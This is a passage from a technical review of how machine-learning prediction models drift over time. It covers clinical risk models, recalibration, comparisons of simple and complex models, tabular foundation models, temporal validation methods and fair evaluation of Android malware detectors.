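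| Model and period | AUROC | Average daily bed error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2016–17 (training data) | 0.860 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Frozen model, 2018–23 | 0.875 | 7.42 | 0.047 |
| Retrained every six months, 2018–23 | 0.893 | 4.02 | 0.026 |
| Retrained every three months, 2018–23 | 0.892 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

The frozen model got better at ranking patients and much worse at forecasting beds, but the rise in bed error from 0.04 to 7.42 exaggerates the change a manager would notice. The hospital saw about 183 patients a day in the training years. Because each patient's admission is uncertain, even a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy would miss by about four beds on a typical day. An average of 0.04 is possible only if days with too many predicted admissions cancel out days with too few. If bed error is an average of this kind, it measures persistent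 bias, and the typical daily miss roughly doubled, from about four beds to about eight.

The later period had about 208 patients a day, so a bias of 7.42 beds means the average predicted risk was off by 3.6 percentage points. The admission rate changed by less than that, from 30.7% in the training years to between 28.1% and 32.5% in each later year. Assigning every patient a 30.7% risk would have put the total off by about 3.5 beds a day, less than half the frozen model's error. The true gap may be smaller because yearly rates smooth out some seasonal variation, but this rule, despite its AUROC of 0.5, may well have forecast beds better than the frozen model, which had an AUROC of 0.875.

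The inputs had changed more than the admission rate. A growing share of patients had a recent earlier visit on record, and the time since that visit was one of the model's most important inputs. Williams and colleagues think this partly explains the drift.

Retraining reduced the bed error by 40 to 46%, and the two schedules did not differ significantly. Even with retraining, the bed error rose over the six years while AUROC improved. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so the most recent changes had little weight.

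### When AUROC falls and the probabilities are still right

AUROC can also fall while calibration holds steady. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. A model that gives every patient the correct risk has an AUROC of 0.74. Later, the patients' risks become more alike, with half at 20% and half at 40%, and the model still gives every patient the correct risk. The average risk is 30% and calibration is perfect in both periods, but AUROC falls to 0.62 because patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

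A model's AUROC can fall substantially when its patients are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models of cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in data from clinical trials. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the trial figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trials' more uniform patients. The study compared different groups of patients rather than different years, but a hospital's patients can also become more uniform over time. A falling AUROC alone therefore does not show that a model's predictions have become less accurate.

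### What a drifting probability does to decisions

Suppose doctors offer a biopsy to anyone with at least a 10% risk of a disease, and the disease's prevalence falls from 20% to 10%, as in the earlier calculation. A patient to whom the frozen model gives a 10% risk now has a true risk of 4.7%. The true risk reaches 10% only where the model predicts 20%. Doctors therefore offer biopsies to patients with predictions between 10% and 20% whose true risk is below the threshold, even though the model ranks patients as well as before.

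*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tracks the effect of fixed alert thresholds at two German hospitals. At one of them, a sepsis model raised an alert in 11.9% of hospital stays in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis occurred in about 1.7% of stays in both years. The number of alerts per case of sepsis rose from about seven to about ten, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.956. Alerts for delirium also rose, from 10.8% of stays to 15.4%, but delirium had become somewhat more common.

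The researchers think the extra alerts probably came from fuller patient records, which gave the models more observations. That can't be the whole explanation, because records at the other hospital also became fuller but its sepsis alerts stayed near 13%.

They also found no significant change in *net benefit*, which credits a model for each true alarm and subtracts a penalty for each false one. For N patients and a threshold probability t, it is

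net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) · t / (1 − t)

The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so net benefit counted a false alarm as only 0.027 of a true one. If all 5.3 extra alerts per 100 stays were false, they would lower net benefit by about 0.0015, compared with a maximum of about 0.017 for a perfect model. A 45% increase in alerts therefore changes this measure little. But the formula doesn't account for nurses beginning to ignore the alerts, which could make the increase matter a great deal on a ward.

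Hospitals can keep the number of alerts steady by flagging a fixed share of patients, such as the riskiest tenth, instead of everyone above a given probability. Inflated probabilities then don't affect who is flagged, as long as the order of patients stays the same. The number of correct alerts can still fall. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a model used across the US veterans' health system, with a cut-off at the 90th percentile of risk. The share of all patients whom the model correctly flagged fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. This kind of fall can happen because the outcome has become rarer or because the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk.

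### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration passes a frozen model's probabilities through a simple formula, which developers fit to recent cases with known outcomes. The rest of the model stays as it was:

corrected log-odds = a + b · (predicted log-odds)

The intercept a moves all the predictions up or down. The slope b spreads them out if it is above 1 and draws them together if it is below 1. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Pure label shift changes only the intercept. In the example of a disease whose prevalence falls from 20% to 10%, a would be −0.81. Recalibrating with any positive slope keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can't repair a ranking that has deteriorated.

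*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a case in which both the calibration intercept and the slope need correcting. The model had an AUROC of 0.905 on a random split of patients at a hospital in Nanjing and 0.881 on 152 patients from the following five months. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), worsened from 0.129 to 0.192. The calibration intercept was −1.23 and the slope was 0.58. If both figures come from one fitted line, a predicted risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 51%, and a predicted 50% to about 23%, so no single correction factor would fix both predictions. A sample of 152 patients gives only a rough estimate of the intercept and slope.

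Correcting the intercept is enough when the overall level of risk has changed and little else has. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a fall in the yearly event rate from 5% to 2%. The C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, was 0.81 at the end of the simulation whether or not they updated the model. Only the calibration intercept drifted, and re-estimating it every quarter worked almost as well as the best method they tried.

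Real data on lung transplants show the same effect. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested ways of updating a model based on US transplants from 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year. That share fell to 13.2% for 2010 to 2015. Re-estimating the intercept each quarter improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113 and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.605 compared with 0.603. Re-estimating all 15 parameters each quarter lowered AUROC to 0.570 and didn't improve the Brier score, because a quarter's data contained only about 60 deaths.

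Recalibration fails when the risk has changed for some patients but not others. If a group of patients all have a 40% risk, and a new treatment halves the risk for the half who receive it, the group's average falls to 30%. Recalibration then gives everyone 30%, which matches the average but is too high for treated patients, whose risk is 20%, and too low for untreated patients, whose risk is still 40%. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a set of reporting guidelines, notes that simple corrections run into difficulty when the effects of the inputs have changed, and that developers may then have to re-estimate those effects.

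Tanner and colleagues also simulated the introduction of a treatment. In one version, the frozen model's calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18 after the treatment was introduced. Quarterly recalibration brought the intercept to between −0.25 and −0.33, and refitting the model with treatment as an input brought it within 0.02 of zero. In another version, refitting also raised the C-index by 0.03 to 0.07, which recalibration could not do.

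Recalibration can even make predictions worse if conditions change again before the next update. The same researchers tested a model of death from COVID-19 on British patient records. They fitted it to data from January to April 2020, then recalibrated it on data from August to October, when deaths were much rarer. In the winter wave that followed, the recalibrated model had an intercept of 3.16, meaning there were about 24 times as many deaths as it predicted. The original model had an intercept of 0.56, meaning there were fewer than twice as many deaths as predicted. Refitted models that could also use regional infection rates had an intercept of −0.04 that winter.

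## Which kinds of model hold up longest?

The results so far don't favour either simple or complex models. Ridge regression stayed accurate on Basel's weather after a neural network had failed, but the regressions' probabilities drifted further than those of the random forest and the neural network among the kidney-injury models. A better comparison would be to train several kinds of model on the same records, freeze them at many different dates and test each one for years afterwards.

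### Simple and complex models on medical records

*Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) introduced EMDOT, a framework for such comparisons. It treats each year in a dataset, or each month for COVID-19, as a possible release date. For every date, the researchers trained a model on records up to that point, tested it on held-out patients from the most recent year, and then tested it unaltered on every later year. Averaging over release dates gives a typical score for models of each age.

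Researchers compared how logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network performed as the models aged, and also scored each type in the usual way, on a random split of all years. For predicting five-year survival in people with colon cancer, the random-split AUROCs were 0.867 for logistic regression, 0.871 for boosted trees and 0.873 for the neural network. The two more complex types also led when newly trained, but they fell behind logistic regression once they were about four years old. On national COVID-19 records, the random-split AUROCs were 0.837, 0.850 and 0.844 respectively, and the order reversed after about seven months.

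*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) reports slightly revised scores and adds chest X-rays, on which only one kind of model was tested. The table covers the other datasets.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network | Order as the models aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer survival | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.869 | Regression passed both after 4 to 5 years |
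| Lung cancer survival | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.898 | Regression passed both after about 4 years |
| COVID-19 deaths, national | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.852 | Regression passed both after about 7 months |
| Breast cancer survival | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.891 | Trees led throughout; regression passed the network after about 30 years |
| Deaths awaiting a liver transplant | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.847 | Trees led throughout |
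| Deaths in intensive care | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.898 | Regression led throughout |
| COVID-19 deaths, Pennsylvania | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.928 | All three stayed close |

Logistic regression overtook both complex models in three of the seven datasets. In two others, boosted trees were the best choice however old the models were, so simple models do not always last longer, even within American medical records.

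Except for the intensive-care network, the models in each row start within 0.015 of one another. These are not exact ties at release, because the random splits drew training data from all years. The reversals are still good evidence of divergence, because a model that leads when new and trails later has declined relative to the other. However, they show only which model was ahead, not the size of its lead.

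The results for the oldest models also come from few release dates. The cancer records run from 1975 to 2013, and the first simulated release is in 1978. The average at age four therefore covers 32 release dates, but the average at age thirty covers only six, all between 1978 and 1983. The evidence that the breast-cancer network eventually performs worse than logistic regression thus comes from networks trained on data from around 1980.

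### Recent records or the full history

SEER, the registry that supplied the cancer records, introduced a four-digit scheme for coding the extent of a tumour in 1983, replaced it with a ten-digit one in 1988, and dropped that in 2003. On the lung-cancer data, the AUROC of newly trained models jumped in 1983 and again in 1988, when the new codes gave them better information. Many of these models later lost accuracy when SEER stopped using the codes that had raised their validation scores.

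The size of a model's performance drop in 2003 depended on how far back its training data went. Zhou and colleagues trained one set of models on all the records up to the release date and another on only the latest four years. Lung-cancer models released after 1988 avoided the drop if they were trained on all the records, but the four-year models did show it once their training data no longer included records from before 1988.

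The researchers' explanation is that a model with the full history could still use inputs that predated the ten-digit codes. It probably helped that they made "blank" its own category, because a model whose training data included patients from before 1988 had already learned to predict survival with those fields blank. A model trained only on 1988 to 1991 had almost no such cases to learn from.

For breast and lung cancer, the four-year and full-history models performed about equally at validation, but the four-year models were significantly worse when both were 8 to 22 years old. Models trained on a random sample of the full history, the same size as the four-year set, also beat the four-year models at those ages. The advantage therefore came from the variety of the records and not just their number.

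In the intensive-care, liver, chest X-ray and Pennsylvania COVID-19 data, the full history also gave more durable models, but the reduced sample did no better than the recent window, so the benefit probably came from having more cases. The national COVID-19 data were the exception, with recent records giving better models at every age. That dataset had the most patients (941,140) and the fewest inputs, so even a short window held enough cases to fit a logistic regression well.

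The choice of history also affects how complex a model can usefully be. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a bound that splits the error of a stock-return forecast into three parts:

error ≲ misspecification + estimation error + cost of outdated data

A more flexible model can represent more complicated patterns, which reduces misspecification but increases estimation error. A longer training window reduces that error but brings in data from conditions that no longer hold. When conditions have just changed, a simple model fitted to a short window can therefore beat a complex one fitted to decades of data.

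The researchers designed a procedure that chooses the model and the window together, and tested it on 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its R² was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window, while the medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero. In the 2001 recession, however, the best long window came close, with an R² of 0.117 against the procedure's 0.125.

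These forecasters could choose a new model as conditions changed, whereas Zhou and colleagues left theirs unchanged, in some cases for decades. That difference may explain why recent data look better in finance and a long history looks better in most of the medical records. Recent data suit a model that will soon be replaced, but a model that has to last fifteen years benefits from training on several sets of conditions, since some of them may return. The medical results are consistent with this explanation. In intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays, models trained on the recent window performed as well as those trained on the long history, or slightly better, when they were new, but worse when they were old.

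### A century of yearbook portraits

Holzinger and Colletti compared a wider range of designs. They trained each model on all the data up to a cut-off s and recorded the scores A(s, t) from the earlier decomposition in a *drift matrix*, with a row for each training cut-off s and a column for each test period t. The diagonal cells are scores on held-out data from the last training period, and the cells with t > s are scores on later data. The researchers averaged each group and called the difference between the two averages the model's decay.

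One of their datasets is a fuller version of the yearbook collection described earlier, with 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify by sex. The researchers trained twelve networks on the portraits alone, including plain networks, which treat an image as an unordered list of pixels, and convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns wherever they occur. They also used nine *pretrained encoders*, large networks already trained on other images. They kept each encoder's parameters fixed and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

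The table shows six of the 21 models. The last column gives the loss as a share of each model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | Own period | Later years | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large plain network | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Smallest plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
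| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32 (pretrained) | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The smallest plain network lost the fewest points of accuracy of all 21 models. The large convolutional network lost nearly twice as many but was still about 17 points more accurate on later portraits, so it is the better choice of the two. The small network had little accuracy to lose, and it lost a larger share of it than the large network did. DINOv3-S, which lost the second-fewest points, lost half of its accuracy.

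The models started at different levels of performance, and the averages behind the table aren't quite comparable either. A model trained up to 1905 contributes one cell to the own-period average and 103 to the later average, while a model trained up to 2012 contributes one to each. If every cell is filled, about three-quarters of the later cells come from the earlier half of the training cut-offs, when the models had far fewer portraits to learn from. Some of the measured decay therefore reflects the poor performance of models with little training data, such as those trained on 1905 alone, which were close to guessing from the start.

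Fixing the training cut-off removes this problem and makes it possible to match models by their accuracy in the final training year. The next table pairs networks trained only on portraits with pretrained encoders that had similar accuracy in that year.

| Trained up to | Trained on portraits only | Final year → later years | Pretrained encoder | Final year → later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Small convolutional | 95.0% → 79.1% | CLIP-B32 | 94.3% → 69.9% |
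| 1944 | Small convolutional | 95.0% → 79.1% | ConvNeXt-S | 96.3% → 78.5% |
| 1944 | Medium plain | 93.4% → 77.6% | EVA02-B | 93.1% → 67.9% |
| 1978 | Small convolutional | 72.7% → 81.1% | ResNet50 | 72.7% → 70.7% |
| 1978 | Smallest plain | 67.9% → 69.4% | CLIP-B32 | 69.9% → 74.8% |

Three of these pairs ended up 9 to 10 points apart. A typical year has only about 110 test portraits, so each starting score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 5 points and the ties are approximate. That error is too small to explain a later gap of 10 points on its own. But the pairs don't all favour the same side. ConvNeXt-S finished level with its partner, and CLIP-B32 beat the smallest plain network after 1978.

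Holzinger and Colletti conclude that pretrained encoders decline more gradually. That is true of the averages over all cut-offs, but not of models trained up to 1944, where the encoders lost 21.4 points on average, the convolutional networks 16.7 and the plain networks 12.4. The encoders lost more even though their pretraining used images collected decades later, an advantage that no real model from 1944 could have had.

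After 1978, most models of every kind became more accurate. Portraits from that year were unusually hard to classify, and later ones were easier. A ranking of models by durability can therefore change completely if a different release date is used.

### Do the most useful features fade first?

Holzinger and Colletti propose an explanation for the pattern in their averages. Designs that are good at finding the details that best separate the classes score highest on data from their own period. Those details, such as hairstyles, are also the most tied to that period, so they are the first to stop separating the classes. If this is right, the model with the best validation score will often decline fastest.

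They support this with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. For a convolutional network trained on data up to 1970, these pixels form two compact spots around the eyes, while for a plain network they are spread over the whole picture, including the background. The maps are suggestive but don't show that the details around the eyes became less informative in later decades. The cancer registry's codes are a clearer example of the same idea, because the dates when they became useful and when they vanished are both on record.

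Differences in size complicate the comparison. The large plain network, with about 2.1 million parameters, lost 5.1 points more than the smallest one, which has the same design but about 98,000 parameters. The large convolutional network is the same size as the large plain one and lost only 1.5 points more. Most of the difference in points lost between the steadiest network and the best one therefore appears between two plain networks. Larger networks don't always lose more, though. Among vision transformers, another type of image network, the largest lost the least.

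The researchers trained each image model with five random seeds and each text model with three, and ran no significance tests. They advise against reading much into small differences in rank.

The two text datasets also give the hypothesis mixed support. In one, models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. Their accuracy is measured by mean squared error, with each star rating weighted equally. The error rose from 0.681 to 0.797 for a small recurrent network, from 0.686 to 0.776 for a small transformer, and from 0.757 to 0.834 for a simpler network that ignores word order. The simpler network's error rose least, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was still the least accurate of the three on later reviews.

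Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the simpler design was more accurate on later reviews. Its three versions had an average error of 0.993, compared with 1.101 for the recurrent networks. By the first half of 2017, with more reviews to train on, the recurrent networks were ahead again, at 0.794 compared with 0.817. Complex designs may therefore lose accuracy over time mainly when they have too little training data.

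Two versions of one convolutional text model also tied in that first half of 2014, both with an error of 0.782. The larger, more complex version held up better: its error later averaged 0.935, compared with 1.078 for the smaller one.

The other text task was to assign scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 to seven subjects. The networks that the researchers trained themselves started with average AUROCs of about 97% to 98%, and all lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. Models that started with similar scores mostly kept similar scores. All of these networks took their inputs from the same pretrained language encoder, RoBERTa, so they had little room to rely on different clues. Because RoBERTa dates from 2019, even a model trained on abstracts up to 2000 had indirect access to later vocabulary, and its decline is probably understated.

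Two other pretrained encoders, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, lost 7.3 and 6.5 points on the abstracts. They had started lowest, at about 92% and 93%, so here the weakest models declined most, contrary to the hypothesis. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews, so an encoder that holds up on one task may not hold up on another.

### Models with more parameters than training cases

Finance is an extreme test of complexity because some forecasters use models with far more parameters than observations. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, analyze linear models of this kind under concept drift. Let β₀ and β₁ be the true coefficients during training and later, respectively. Let c be the number of parameters divided by the number of training cases, and σ² the noise variance.

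Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with equal variance, and the model observes all the relevant ones. For large models, the expected squared distance between the forecast and the best possible forecast is then

σ² · c/(1 − c) + ‖β₁ − β₀‖²  when c < 1

σ²/(c − 1) + ‖β₁ − β₀‖²/c + (1 − 1/c) · ‖β₁‖²  when c > 1

The term ‖β₁ − β₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. When c is above 1, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and the model uses the smallest. This shrinks its forecasts towards zero, so drift affects them less, but they miss much of the signal.

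For example, let σ² and the squared size of both sets of coefficients be 1, and let the squared change be 0.5. A model with a quarter as many parameters as cases has an error of 0.33 before the change and 0.83 after it. A model with fifty times as many parameters as cases has an error of 1.00 before and 1.01 after, but always forecasting zero would give an error of 1. The larger model is steady for much the same reason as the weakest yearbook network, which had learned too little for its performance to drop much.

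In the same setting, Coqueret and Laguerre also consider an investor who bets in proportion to the forecast. The investor's expected return is proportional to the overlap between the old and new coefficients, β₀ · β₁. In the example, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.75, so both models lose a quarter of their expected return. But when the signal is weak, as it usually is for stock returns, the loss measured against the volatility of the investor's returns is greater for models with more parameters than cases.

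The researchers then tested a strategy for the American stock market that turns 15 economic indicators into 600 inputs and fits them to the previous 12 months. At one standard setting, it earned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. A simpler strategy used the 15 indicators directly. With a light penalty on large coefficients, it lost an average of 5.87% a month from 1930 to 2019, while the complex strategy gained 6.51%. With a heavy penalty, the simple strategy earned slightly more than the complex one, 6.40% against 5.75%.

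The penalty therefore affected which strategy won more than the number of inputs did. The comparison shows that a method's success in one fifteen-year period does little to predict its success in the next. It doesn't measure how a model performs over time without refitting, because the researchers refitted both models every month. The two models also didn't start with equal validation scores.

### Tabular foundation models

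*Tabular foundation models*, a newer kind of model that includes TabPFN and TabICL, may change what it means for a model to age. They are networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. A user supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and the network predicts the new outcomes without any change to its parameters. A hospital could therefore update such a model by supplying newer records. To freeze it completely, the hospital would have to keep both the network and the table of past cases fixed.

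There is reason to expect worse predictions if the table of past cases gets old. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that pretraining usually draws the past cases and the new ones from the same distribution. A network pretrained this way gets no practice with new cases that differ from the old ones.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three datasets. On one, about whether borrowers repay a line of credit, the models had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74 on familiar data. Their scores differed more on 6,914 borrowers from a group with a different repayment rate. The two TabICL models did best on that group despite middling scores on familiar data, and Mitra's score fell the most. The familiar test set had only 278 borrowers, too few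 to distinguish most of these models beforehand, since each AUROC on it had a standard error of at least 0.03.

In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under concept drift and, by a smaller margin, under covariate shift.

Loza and colleagues compared different regions, levels of poverty and repayment rates rather than earlier and later years, so their results resemble divergence over time but don't measure it. The changes in the data may be larger or smaller than those that would occur over five years of a model's use, and a ranking of models under one type of change may not hold under another.

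The time-ordered TabReD benchmark provides more direct evidence about other neural networks for tabular data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that on one TabReD classification task, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.017 for one design and about 0.002 for two others. With a spread of 0.017, a single trained copy is a poor guide to how well that design holds up over time.

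*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) describes a foundation model designed specifically for change over time, pretrained on synthetic tables in which the relations between variables gradually shift. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift and found that it still lost accuracy. It did measurably worse than the ordinary version on three of them, all collections of images. These image datasets are very different from the gradual changes it was built for, so its value on tables of later hospital or bank records remains an open question.

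## Can tests before release show which model will last?

A developer choosing a model today does not have the later records that let researchers see which models lasted in these comparisons. Instead, developers usually pick a past date, build the candidate models from records before it, and test them on records after it.

### Treating a past date as the present

A single temporal split tests models once on data from later years than the data used to build them. Suppose a hospital has records from 2016 to 2025. It fits several models to the records from 2016 to 2021, uses 2022 to choose their settings, and then scores the unaltered models on 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately. The scores show how well each model performed under the changes of those three years, but not how well it would perform under a different kind of change, such as the Boston hospital's switch to a new record system.

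The hospital also won't normally release the models it tested. It will refit the type of model that did best to all ten years of records, so that the released model has recent data. The test results are therefore evidence about the training method, and using the same method again can produce a model that relies on different clues.

*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the split at several release dates. Zhou and colleagues did this in their medical comparisons and found that scores from splits that ignore dates were too optimistic. If the hospital used release dates at the end of each year from 2018 to 2022 and tested for three years after each, it would have five scores for each model age instead of one. It could then see whether a type of model was ahead after every release date or only after some.

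Five release dates is still a very small sample. Suppose a model's score after three years varies between release dates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over five unrelated dates then has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, even with a million cases in each year. In practice the dates are related, because the three years after a 2020 release and the three years after a 2021 release both include 2022 and 2023. One strange year affects several of the scores, so the true uncertainty is larger.

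### When outcomes arrive years late

Some outcomes take so long to become known that an ordinary temporal split lets information from the future into the training data. American schools use models to identify ninth-graders, aged about 14, who may not graduate. They learn the outcome about four years later, when three more groups of students have already entered ninth grade. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024) examined how this delay affects testing in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*. Education researchers use the term "detector rot" when a model gets worse as it ages.

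Suppose a model learns from the students who entered ninth grade in 2015, whose outcomes were known in 2018. Testing it on the 2016 entrants is not a proper temporal split, even though they entered later, because the model could not have existed in 2016, when those students needed a prediction. The two groups also went through most of high school together, so if graduation rules changed in 2017, the model would have learned the effect from the first group before predicting the second.

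The stricter test uses only students whose inputs were all recorded after the last training outcome, so the first valid test group is the 2019 entrants. This takes eight years of records, four for the training students and four for the test students. The same test would take 24 years of records for a model that makes predictions for first-graders.

Esbenshade and colleagues used records of about 740,000 students in 76 school districts. They trained models on the ninth-graders of 2006 and tested them, without retraining, on every later group up to 2020. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out students from 2006 and 0.84 on the 2020 group. XGBoost fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and logistic regression from 0.86 to 0.78. The three models' scores were within 0.01 of one another on the 2006 students but up to 0.06 apart on the 2020 group, where logistic regression, the simplest model, scored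 lowest.

That order did not hold when the researchers trained the models on three years of entrants instead of one. The random forest and XGBoost fell to about 0.80 in their worst year, while logistic regression fell only to 0.82. Worst-year comparisons are noisy, but a developer who had run only the first test would have rejected logistic regression for a weakness that two more years of training data seem to have removed.

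Esbenshade and colleagues found that, for the pooled districts, cross-validation within a single year and ordinary splits one year ahead gave estimates reasonably close to those of the strict test. When they examined four large districts separately, however, AUROC fell rapidly in one of them, even within the three training years. A single district seldom has enough years of records to run the strict test, so the test is often unavailable to the districts that most need it.

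The models may have stayed generally stable partly because the researchers expressed many inputs relative to other students in the same year, which gave even a frozen model some current information. AUROC would also not reflect a fall in every student's chance of graduating, which may be why the pandemic had no clear effect on it. Results have differed for other educational models. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, which studied models that track what a student has learned, found that the simplest type was the most stable and that complex ones lost predictive power significantly faster.

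### Which records should guide the choice?

Validation data also help determine the final model. A neural network trains in repeated passes through the data, and developers usually keep the version from the pass with the best validation score. If the validation records date from just after the training records, this selects the version that best predicts the near future, though the model may be used on much later data.

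*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* distinguishes two drawbacks of the usual way to split data, which uses the oldest records for training, newer ones for validation and the newest for the final test. The first is that the model never learns from the most recent records before release. When the researchers moved the training records closer to the test period and kept the validation and test sets the same, performance rose by an average of 1.62% across three model designs. The largest gain, 2.19%, was for a design that predicts each case by looking up similar past cases.

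Models also perform worse when the validation records are too close in time to the training records. With the training and test sets fixed, using a validation set further from the training data improved the final models by 0.59% on average.

The researchers' remedy is to train on the newest records and validate on the oldest, the reverse of the usual order. They leave about as much time between the two sets as between training and use. This assumes that data drift about as much backwards as forwards over a given interval. The resulting models did 2.18% better on the later test data than models trained and validated in the usual order.

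Dividing the pre-release records at random gave almost the same gain, 2.17%, but made results much less repeatable. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% on average, compared with 17% for the reversed split.

The choice of validation records also changed which type of model ranked best on the same later test data. With random validation records, TabM, which combines several neural networks, had the best average rank at 2.75, while CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, averaged 3.125. With the reversed split, CatBoost was first at 2.125 and TabM averaged 4.0.

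The researchers used the random split to guide training but still measured success on later records, so these results do not show that a random-split score is a better forecast of later performance. The results are also consistent with the strict test for graduation models. A developer can leave a realistic gap when estimating how well a recipe will do, then train the release model on the newest available records.

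### Changing the inputs on purpose

A *stress test* simulates a change that has not yet happened and so is missing from past records. The evaluator chooses a plausible change, applies it to held-out cases without altering their outcomes, and scores all the candidate models again.

In the earlier example of the blood marker and the referring clinic, three models tied at 90% accuracy. An evaluator could tell them apart years before the clinics merge by shuffling the clinic entries among the test patients, so that the entries carry no information. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar when they shifted the times in hospital records.

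The shuffle does not show whether the clinics will merge. If they stay separate, avoiding the clinic entry gains nothing, and it would reduce accuracy every year in a problem where the two clues work better together. The test also covers only changes that somebody has thought of, and few people building a hospital model in 2018 would have tested it on a pandemic.

Altered records can also be unrealistic. Shuffling one entry by itself may create patients who could not exist, such as a man referred by a maternity clinic, and a model's errors on them are weak evidence of how it will perform later. Removing a clue imitates a change in the inputs, but a new treatment might instead halve the death rate among patients who look the same as before. To test for that, the evaluator has to invent new outcomes, and the result depends on how accurate that guess is.

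Evaluators can more easily imitate a change in how common the outcome is, because they can discard some of the cases that have the outcome or some that don't. In malware research, this kind of adjustment exposed errors as large as those caused by ignoring dates.

### Malware detectors and the order of dates

By the late 2010s, researchers were publishing near-perfect scores for programs that detect malicious Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested three such detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Two of them, a linear model called Drebin and a neural network, used the same features of an app's code. The third, MaMaDroid, is a random forest that uses patterns in how parts of an app call one another.

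The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising an app's age, for instance from its use of a newer Android function.
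3. The share of malicious apps in the test must be realistic, which they put at about 10%.

Breaking the third condition can make a useless detector look excellent. If 90% of test apps are malicious, flagging every app gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. If 10% are malicious, the same rule has an F1 of 0.18. MaMaDroid's results were close to these. After training on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, it was tested on later apps and had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test set was malicious and 0.30 when 10% was.

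To summarise performance over time, the researchers introduced the *area under time*, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are a frozen detector's scores in N successive months, then

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

AUT is roughly the average monthly score, with the first and last months counting half. It gives every month similar weight, however many apps appeared in it. Like any average, it doesn't show how the score changed over time. A detector that stays at 0.6 has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, but only the first is worth keeping after the last month.

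Under cross-validation, which ignores dates, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the two were trained on 2014 data and tested on data from the next two years, they had AUTs of 0.58 and 0.32. The neural network, which had done about as well as Drebin in cross-validation, was now ahead with 0.64. A buyer going by the best published scores would have chosen MaMaDroid, which came last once the test met all three conditions.

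That ranking depended partly on how the researchers trained the models. When they tuned the share of malicious apps in the training data for each detector, using only data from 2014, MaMaDroid rose to 0.53 and Drebin to 0.62, just behind the neural network at 0.65.

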